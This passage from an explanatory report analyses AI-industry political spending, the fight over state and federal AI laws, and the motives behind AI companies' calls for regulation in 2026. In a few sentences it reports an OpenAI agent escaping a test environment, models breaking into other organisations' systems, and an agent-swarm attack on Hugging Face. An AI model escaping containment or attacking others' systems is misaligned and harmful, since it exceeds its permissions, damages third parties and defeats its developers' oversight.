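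The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another $1 million to one of those super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

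Anthropic has stipulated that money it gives the nonprofit Public First Action cannot go to elections, Sledge reports. Such a condition has a limited effect, because a nonprofit can spend the restricted money on salaries and research and use other donors' money for campaigns. Between April and June, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily on a congressional race in New York.

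Groups favouring AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections by late June, compared with $22 million by groups favouring a lighter approach, according to figures that Rogelberg cites from Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Yet advocates of regulation sometimes describe the money as one-sided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He has a better case on money in reserve. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, while the bipartisan Public First super PAC had about $494,000. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that relies on tech workers, had nearly $400,000, about an eightieth of Leading the Future's reserves. Olson would have expected a group without a wealthy company or investor behind it to have much less.

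Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. That total includes money from donors who want more rules as well as those who want fewer, so it is a poor measure of how much was spent opposing regulation.

### The race in Manhattan

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Rogelberg gives $27 million, apparently by including other groups that favour regulation. Both writers put spending against Bores at about $8 million, so his supporters spent considerably more than his opponents.

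Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. After the vote, Lasher told the AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". It is also unclear whether the attacks on Bores decided the result, because Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

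Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, suggested to Rogelberg that these groups are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. A legislator in Ohio might see the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores and decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Public First's spending signals that legislators who take up AI safety can expect help. If influencing other politicians matters more to the groups than winning the seat, both could have benefited from their spending in a race that neither won.

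### The November elections

In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) wrote, "Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million in the midterms." Most of that money came from crypto, though people often quote the figure as if it were all AI money. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio alone. According to White's tracker, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

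The most that AI groups spent on a competitive race in November went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Graham by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called Graham "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost.

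Many of these losses had little to do with AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and a Republican who loses in a bad year for Republicans may have lost with or without a super PAC's help. The same reasoning applies to the industry's wins, since a group can advertise a high success rate without changing any results if it backs candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

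OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. This is a convenient position for an AI executive now that the spending has become unpopular, but the congressional results support it.

The results may differ at state level. The $79 million covers only seats in Congress, while most American AI laws so far have come from the states. Meta had already set up super PACs for state races by the autumn of 2025, when Issue One described technology companies as moving deeper into electoral politics. State campaigns are usually much cheaper, so the same money could go further.

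### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, led to the first major contest over a frontier AI law in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused severe harm.

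OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Meta objected to holding developers responsible for how others used models whose weights anyone could download. Investors warned about the effect on start-ups. Few start-ups could spend $100 million training a model, so the bill would have affected most of them only indirectly, for instance if Meta had stopped publishing models that they used.

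Some critics of the bill had less money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would discourage companies from sharing models and so harm university research. Li had also founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, so her opinion wasn't entirely independent. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill.

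Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something dangerous. He added that a smaller model might be just as harmful, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

The veto gave the companies what they had asked for, but that is weak evidence that they caused it. Newsom's main argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for regulating uses, which they made without depending on campaign donations. A large developer would also be unlikely to choose this argument, since it implies that a better law would cover more models. On the other hand, a governor who wanted to please the industry would still have needed a respectable reason, and independent critics had supplied several. A year later Newsom signed a milder law on frontier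 AI that relies mostly on disclosure. He could have done so because the critics had persuaded him or because the companies would accept this law.

The amendments made to SB 1047 before the veto are better evidence of influence. Anthropic wrote to the legislature asking for specific changes, and the legislature then dropped a proposed new state agency and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic gave the amended bill tentative support. It wasn't one of the bill's leading opponents, but its influence is the easiest to trace, and it made the bill weaker.

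### Attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption means that a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. It is an efficient goal for companies that dislike state AI laws, because one vote in Congress could replace campaigns in fifty states. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing for pre-emption.

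The first big attempt was a provision in Donald Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying, on all subjects, in the first half of that year, and Issue One accuses them of pushing for a provision in the bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less opposed to it than that vote implies, because Ted Cruz, its main supporter there, also voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, the size of the defeat suggests that companies could not simply buy votes.

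An attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill failed later in 2025. In December Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal move towards pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's AI law has become the main test case in court.

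In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

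Congress has still not passed a law pre-empting state AI rules. Transformer reported in December that none of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, including a revised bill from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. After 18 months of effort, the companies that want pre-emption have an executive order and some lawsuits, but the state laws mostly remain in force.

### The cost of fifty different laws

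Opponents of state AI laws have a serious argument. A developer normally sells the same model across the country, so if California requires a change to it, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote on California's law. Each state could also define "frontier model" differently, and a company would need lawyers to keep track of the definitions. State officials also lack the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so there is a good case for doing that work nationally.

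The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how the laws differ. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another requires them within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. It has a much bigger problem if one state requires it to keep users' conversations as evidence and another requires it to delete them.

The highest estimate of what New York's RAISE Act would cost a developer is about $416,000 in the first year. If every state passed a different but equally demanding law, and work done for one state were useless in the others, the total would be roughly $21 million. That is about 4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, which is a real burden, but it is trivial for the largest companies. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is much stronger for small firms with no legal department, which can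 be covered by laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software.

A strict national law would remove the patchwork of state laws just as well as a lax one, so the objection supports uniform rules, not weak ones. The 2025 moratorium contained no national safety standard to replace the state laws it would have suspended, so it would mainly have removed rules. The 2026 draft fit the stated reason better because it combined a freeze with audits. Leading the Future asks for both a single rulebook and light regulation, which are separate aims. One test of a company's sincerity about the patchwork is whether it would support a national law as strict as the strictest state's.

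### Did the money change anything?

Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they have paid for. The AI contests give that claim mixed support. Donors often support people who already agree with them. Andreessen would probably oppose strict AI laws with or without a super PAC, and a candidate who has always favoured light regulation doesn't need $1 million to keep favouring it. Most bills also fail regardless of spending. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, nearly all of which would have been unlikely to pass even without lobbying by AI companies.

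Research on other industries has found similar results. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations affect how members of Congress vote. About three quarters of the results showed no clear effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Donations do seem to help donors get meetings. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local campaigners. When the group said the campaigners were donors, senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend.

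Spending against an AI rule could be worthwhile even if it has only a small effect. If a rule would cost the AI industry $10 billion, a $100 million campaign against it breaks even by lowering the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point, which is too small a change for anyone to detect in a single vote. Kang (2016) found a similar pattern in lobbying over American energy policy. Lobbying barely changed the chance that a policy would pass, but it paid for itself because so much money depended on the policies.

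Opponents of regulation also have the easier task, because they win whenever Congress does nothing, as it usually does. Supporters have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president. If a legislator drops an idea for a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, there is no vote to study. The industry's losses in November are therefore good evidence that its money couldn't decide competitive races, but much weaker evidence that the money had no effect on which rules legislators proposed.

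Researchers could get better evidence by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the letters companies sent about it, as people did with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, and checking whether independent experts had asked for the same changes. If only the company had asked for a change, its influence would be the most likely explanation. A company's internal messages might show what it expected in return for a donation, though outsiders usually see such messages only when a court orders their release.

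If Leading the Future's attack on Bores in the Manhattan race frightened other politicians, it should have frightened those facing a difficult primary more than those with a safe seat. Researchers could test this by comparing how many AI bills each group sponsored before June 2026 with how many it sponsors in 2027. A sharp fall only among legislators facing difficult primaries would suggest that the money had deterred them from sponsoring AI bills, even though Bores, its main target, lost to someone with the same views on AI.

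## Why leading AI companies ask to be regulated

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies asked governments to limit what their companies may do, while some of the industry's money paid for campaigns against such limits. Anthropic went furthest, asking for a law that would let officials stop it from training a model. Few businesses volunteer for that kind of supervision. One explanation is that the companies are caught in a dangerous race and want someone to slow them all at once. Another is that the largest companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

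### What they asked for

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported disclosure laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained in June why the company had not asked for more. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability seemed to show that the dangers had arrived.

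The June proposal treats models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Anyone who trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework that accompanied the essay, calls for enforcement "with teeth" but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

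*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower progress as well as safer products. One reason was that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

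Amodei's rivals agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them had yet agreed to a particular limit. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards. The same document says OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher, the development Amodei most wanted to slow, though with people remaining involved in the process.

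The US government responded with a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

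By the end of November there was still no federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then named five principles for one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block training as well as release;
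- evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly an employee's access;
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period, which *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives as 60 to 90 days. A company that finished a much more capable model on 1 March could not use it to help build the next one until some time between 30 April and 30 May. As Stanton describes it, the wait restricts research but not sales, so the company could still earn money from the new model in the meantime.

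OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

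They did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The score is objective and easy to compute, but it doesn't measure danger directly. Further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the memo, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair to the memo as it stands, because it gives no number for the limit and so nobody could break it, though a government could supply a number.

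Statements by two other executives are compatible with almost any law. According to VandeHei and Allen, that week Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

### Two companies in a race

A company can want a rule that it would never follow if its competitors didn't. Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI carefully or hastily. The table shows their yearly profits, in invented units.

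| | Company B is careful | Company B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 8 |
| Company A hurries | A earns 8, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by hurrying and 6 by being careful. If B hurries, A earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both hurry and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful.

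A promise doesn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain by breaking it. A law that fined companies more than 2 units for hurrying would solve it, because hurrying would then yield less than 6 units against a careful rival and less than 3 against a hurrying one. On this account, the White House accord is weak because it is "morally binding" but imposes no fine.

The companies might manage without a law if they compete year after year. Suppose A is careful until B hurries, and then hurries every year after that. If B cheats, it gains 2 units that year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating doesn't pay as long as B values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But this works only if A can see that B has cheated, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators. The threat also fails if one company expects to get so far ahead this year that its rival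 can never punish it. That could happen if recursive self-improvement works as Amodei fears.

The race explanation also weakens a test that Sacks proposed in September. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In the example, a company that slows down alone earns 3 instead of 4, so it could refuse the dare to avoid that loss and still sincerely want a rule for both.

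Two companies that cared only about money would still ask for the rule, because it raises their profits from 4 to 6. A company would therefore ask for a law that binds everyone whether it was worried about safety or only wanted more profit.

### The same table as a cartel

The table would also describe two companies that would like to fix prices if "careful" meant "keeps its prices high" and "hurries" meant "cuts its prices". Each is tempted to undercut the other, and both would gain from an agreement that stopped them. Competition law forbids such agreements because customers pay for the extra profit.

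A lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google makes roughly this complaint. It alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for subscriptions (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 21 September 2026). If the price stays the same, a subscriber who expected a better model in March and gets it in June has lost three months' use of it.

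The suit may be weakest on whether there was an agreement. American courts generally require more than evidence that rivals acted alike, and chief executives who publicly endorse an essay may only share an opinion. They could also have agreed privately, but the plaintiffs would have to prove it. Amodei conceded in September that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult and would need the government's support. A law requiring every company to wait 60 days would remove most of the difficulty, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

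A safety rule differs from a cartel in its effect on everyone outside the two companies. Suppose that when both companies are careful, customers lose 6 units because products arrive later, but the expected damage to the public falls from 20 to 5. The public gains 9 units overall, and the companies' extra profit is no reason to object. If the damage falls only from 20 to 18, the public loses 4 units overall. Examining the companies' motives therefore can't settle how dangerous AI is or how much a slowdown would help.

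### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to help, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The same pattern could apply to AI regulation, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the largest AI companies as the bootleggers. Anthropic is unusual because it campaigns for AI safety and is also one of those companies.

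Rules can help large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A safety plan takes about as long to write whether the company has ten customers or ten million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends 10%. The large company might welcome the expense if it drives the small one out of business.

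According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November proposals, calling the plan "regulatory capture" and its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He argued that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building. Sacks is a venture capitalist by profession, so he is not a neutral judge of what start-ups need either.

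His arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the small company has to comply. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The company with $100 million would pay nothing, and one just over that threshold would pay about 2% of its revenue. Such a law would put a large company trying to crush small rivals at a disadvantage.

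Amodei's June proposal, however, sets its threshold by computing power, not revenue. It would therefore apply to a start-up with no sales that had raised billions from investors to train a frontier model, the sort of company most likely to threaten Anthropic. But the paperwork would do little to stop such a company, since $10 million of compliance would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run.

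A delay in approval would hurt a start-up more than having to produce safety plans and undergo audits. If the start-up spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell until a regulator approves its first model, a three-month wait would cost it $150 million. An established company can keep selling last year's model while the regulator tests this year's. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against slow approvals than against safety plans and audits, and a legislature could answer part of it by giving the regulator a deadline.

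The small custom models that Sacks mentioned are mostly adapted from larger ones. A bank might take a model whose weights are public and train it a little further on its own documents. This takes so little computing power that a threshold would normally exempt the bank, unless the law also counted the power used to train the original. VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates worry about such models because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers makes regulatory capture less likely, but it may leave some dangerous models unregulated.

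### Who gains from which limit

Limits on pace raise a different worry, because they can affect which company stays ahead. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 80. If a speed limit allows every company 10 points a year, the leader will still be 20 points ahead in ten years. If the law instead caps scores at 110, the leader reaches the cap in a year and has to wait, while the rival can catch up in three years.

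Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race commercially. If so, the limit Anthropic requested on the industry's rate of progress would protect its position, and the ceiling OpenAI requested would help OpenAI catch up. This suggests that commercial interest may have shaped the requests, but it is only one case, and it is not clear that Anthropic's models were technically ahead of OpenAI's. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would fall mainly on the leader, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities.

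Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic wants the government to require everyone to use tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. Under such a law, a company that already spends $50 million a year on evaluators would pay nothing more, while a rival without any would have to spend the full $50 million.

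A sincere company might do the same, though, adopting the precautions it believed in and then asking for a law to make the others follow. The proposed waiting period fits Karpf's account less well, because it would slow Anthropic too. It would last 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but as Karpf replies, the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, with the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such backing. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn that much from the same funders are not very independent, and that many who earn a fifth of it will end up applying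 for a job at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Karpf's broader claim, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, misdescribes Amodei's proposals. In his June essay, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But until Congress passes legislation, the industry is left to regulate itself, and Karpf's objections to self-regulation apply in full.

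### Fine print that costs something

The details of what a company asks for can be better evidence of its motives than the request itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two passages that don't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. He also says complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would probably ask for a single lenient national law and a shield against liability.

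The position on liability is the better evidence of the two. A patchwork of state laws is one more fixed cost, so a large company might not mind it if small rivals have to bear it as well. But a company worth over a trillion dollars has far more to lose in court than a start-up does. Amodei defends only the existing kind of liability, though, in which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and does not ask for strict liability.

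Current politics also make it less risky for companies to ask for strict laws. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. A company that expects a veto can gain goodwill by calling for such laws, with little risk of having to obey them.

A company might also ask for regulation because it expects a law and wants to help write it. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Executives could therefore support the same public statement whether they fear AI itself or a ban like the one Sanders wants.

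Staff are another audience for these companies' calls for regulation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Amodei describes deliberately using pressure from employees. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

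### What they have given up

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. Stanton reports that it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and its alignment work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that over 100 staff moved to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The company also now waits 14 days before a new model may help with research on its successors, a period that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

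A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if rivals are only months behind, but outsiders can't easily verify it because they don't know what the schedule would otherwise have been. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If that is so, some delay may have been unavoidable. Amodei says no incident prompted it. The embedded evaluators have started work and could confirm or contradict such statements if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

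OpenAI says it took a larger pause. According to Constantin, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. That accident had already embarrassed OpenAI, so a purely commercial company might have done the same. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models first broke into other organisations' systems.

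Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after Karpf had remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* gives the price as $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

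This doesn't show that OpenAI is the more cautious of the two. Basu writes that when Altman announced the delay, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was still trying to raise money. Selling shares doesn't prove that Anthropic's warnings are false either, since a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to influence others needs a lot of capital. The sale matters more because shareholders who paid $83 will lose money if a competitor overtakes Anthropic during a voluntary pause, and some will object to pausing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but they aren't obliged to choose the pause.

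In its prospectus, the document that describes a share sale to investors, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some critics think AI companies exaggerate such dangers to make their products sound powerful. This warning is weak evidence either way, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

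On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

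In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and his colleagues said they had acted within the working norms of the time and had not leaked to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They said Wang had coined the term "pacing". They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

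Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence consists of private messages and internal rules that OpenAI has not published. Even a company that takes safety seriously may have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, though secrecy could also be a pretext. Whatever the reason for the firings, the remaining staff will say less to evaluators if they believe that talking to METR could get them fired. That would undermine the outside checks that OpenAI accepted in the White House accord ten days before the announcement.

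### Signs that would separate the motives

OpenAI's words and its leaders' conduct differ most in political donations. Brockman signed the November memo asking for limits, but he is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. These positions are consistent if he wants an international limit on superintelligence and few rules on anything less. Still, he has given far more of his own money to support few rules than to support limits. Anthropic's $20 million for groups that want stronger safeguards matches its stated position, though it would also be a sensible investment for a company hoping for rules that hurt its rivals.

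A self-interested company is as likely as a sincere one to call for regulation in general, or to adopt a precaution before asking for a law, so neither action helps show a company's motive. The choices a company makes once legislators start writing the details are more informative.

| Detail of the law | Choice that suggests fear of AI | Choice that suggests protection from rivals |
|---|---|---|
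| Evaluators | The government chooses and pays them | The company chooses and pays them |
| New competitors | Fast decisions, with help for newcomers | Slow approvals that only an established company can survive |
| Lawsuits | Companies stay liable even if they comply | Compliance protects them |
| Limits on pace | The most capable model waits longest | Every company keeps its present rank |

Anthropic has chosen the more expensive answer on lawsuits. Its position on evaluators is mixed, since the June essay would allow either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, while the company uses its present evaluators voluntarily. Neither company's leaders have been tested much on the other two questions, because Congress has not yet presented them with a detailed proposal that is likely to become law.

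When California's SB 1047 was close to passing in 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill. Amodei now says it was too early then for that kind of law. If a bill that includes a power to block training reaches the same stage in 2027, the letters that Anthropic and OpenAI send about it will be better evidence of their motives than their essays. So will their response if a competitor releases a better model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait.

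## How governments have weighed caution against innovation

Governments have made very different choices about frontier AI. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan but can't stop a release. The US federal government has no law on frontier models, yet in June 2026 it took two of Anthropic's models offline. Britain tests frontier models closely but depends on their developers to cooperate.

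| | Who it covers | What a developer must show | Can officials stop a release? | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU, with heavier duties for the largest models | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing the model | The Commission can adjust the threshold, but most other changes need legislation |
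| California and New York | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | That it follows its own published safety plan | No | New legislation |
| US federal practice | Companies that join a voluntary review | Whatever officials ask for, under an unpublished framework | In effect, yes | The president can change it at any time |
| United Kingdom | Companies in fields that already have a regulator | Depends on the field | Only for particular products, such as medical devices | Each regulator updates its own guidance |

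### Europe's guidance on precaution

The EU worked out how to apply precaution long before it regulated AI. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) starts from the conflict between protecting health and the environment and preserving the freedom of people and industry. Under this guidance, protective measures should be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen and consistent with similar measures. Officials should compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of doing nothing, and review measures as scientific evidence improves.

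These conditions are also meant to prevent what the European Commission called "a disguised form of protectionism". If a country banned a foreign model over an unproven danger but allowed a domestic one with the same abilities, the ban would not meet the conditions, even if the danger turned out to be real.

The guidance takes a middle position on the burden of proof. According to the EU's official summary, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities acting under the precautionary principle may require a producer to prove that a product is safe, but only case by case. The Wingspread statement would have required such proof as a general rule.

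The guidance is a sensible checklist, but two officials who disagree about how likely a disaster is can follow every step and still reach different conclusions about whether a licence is proportionate.

### The AI Act's tiers

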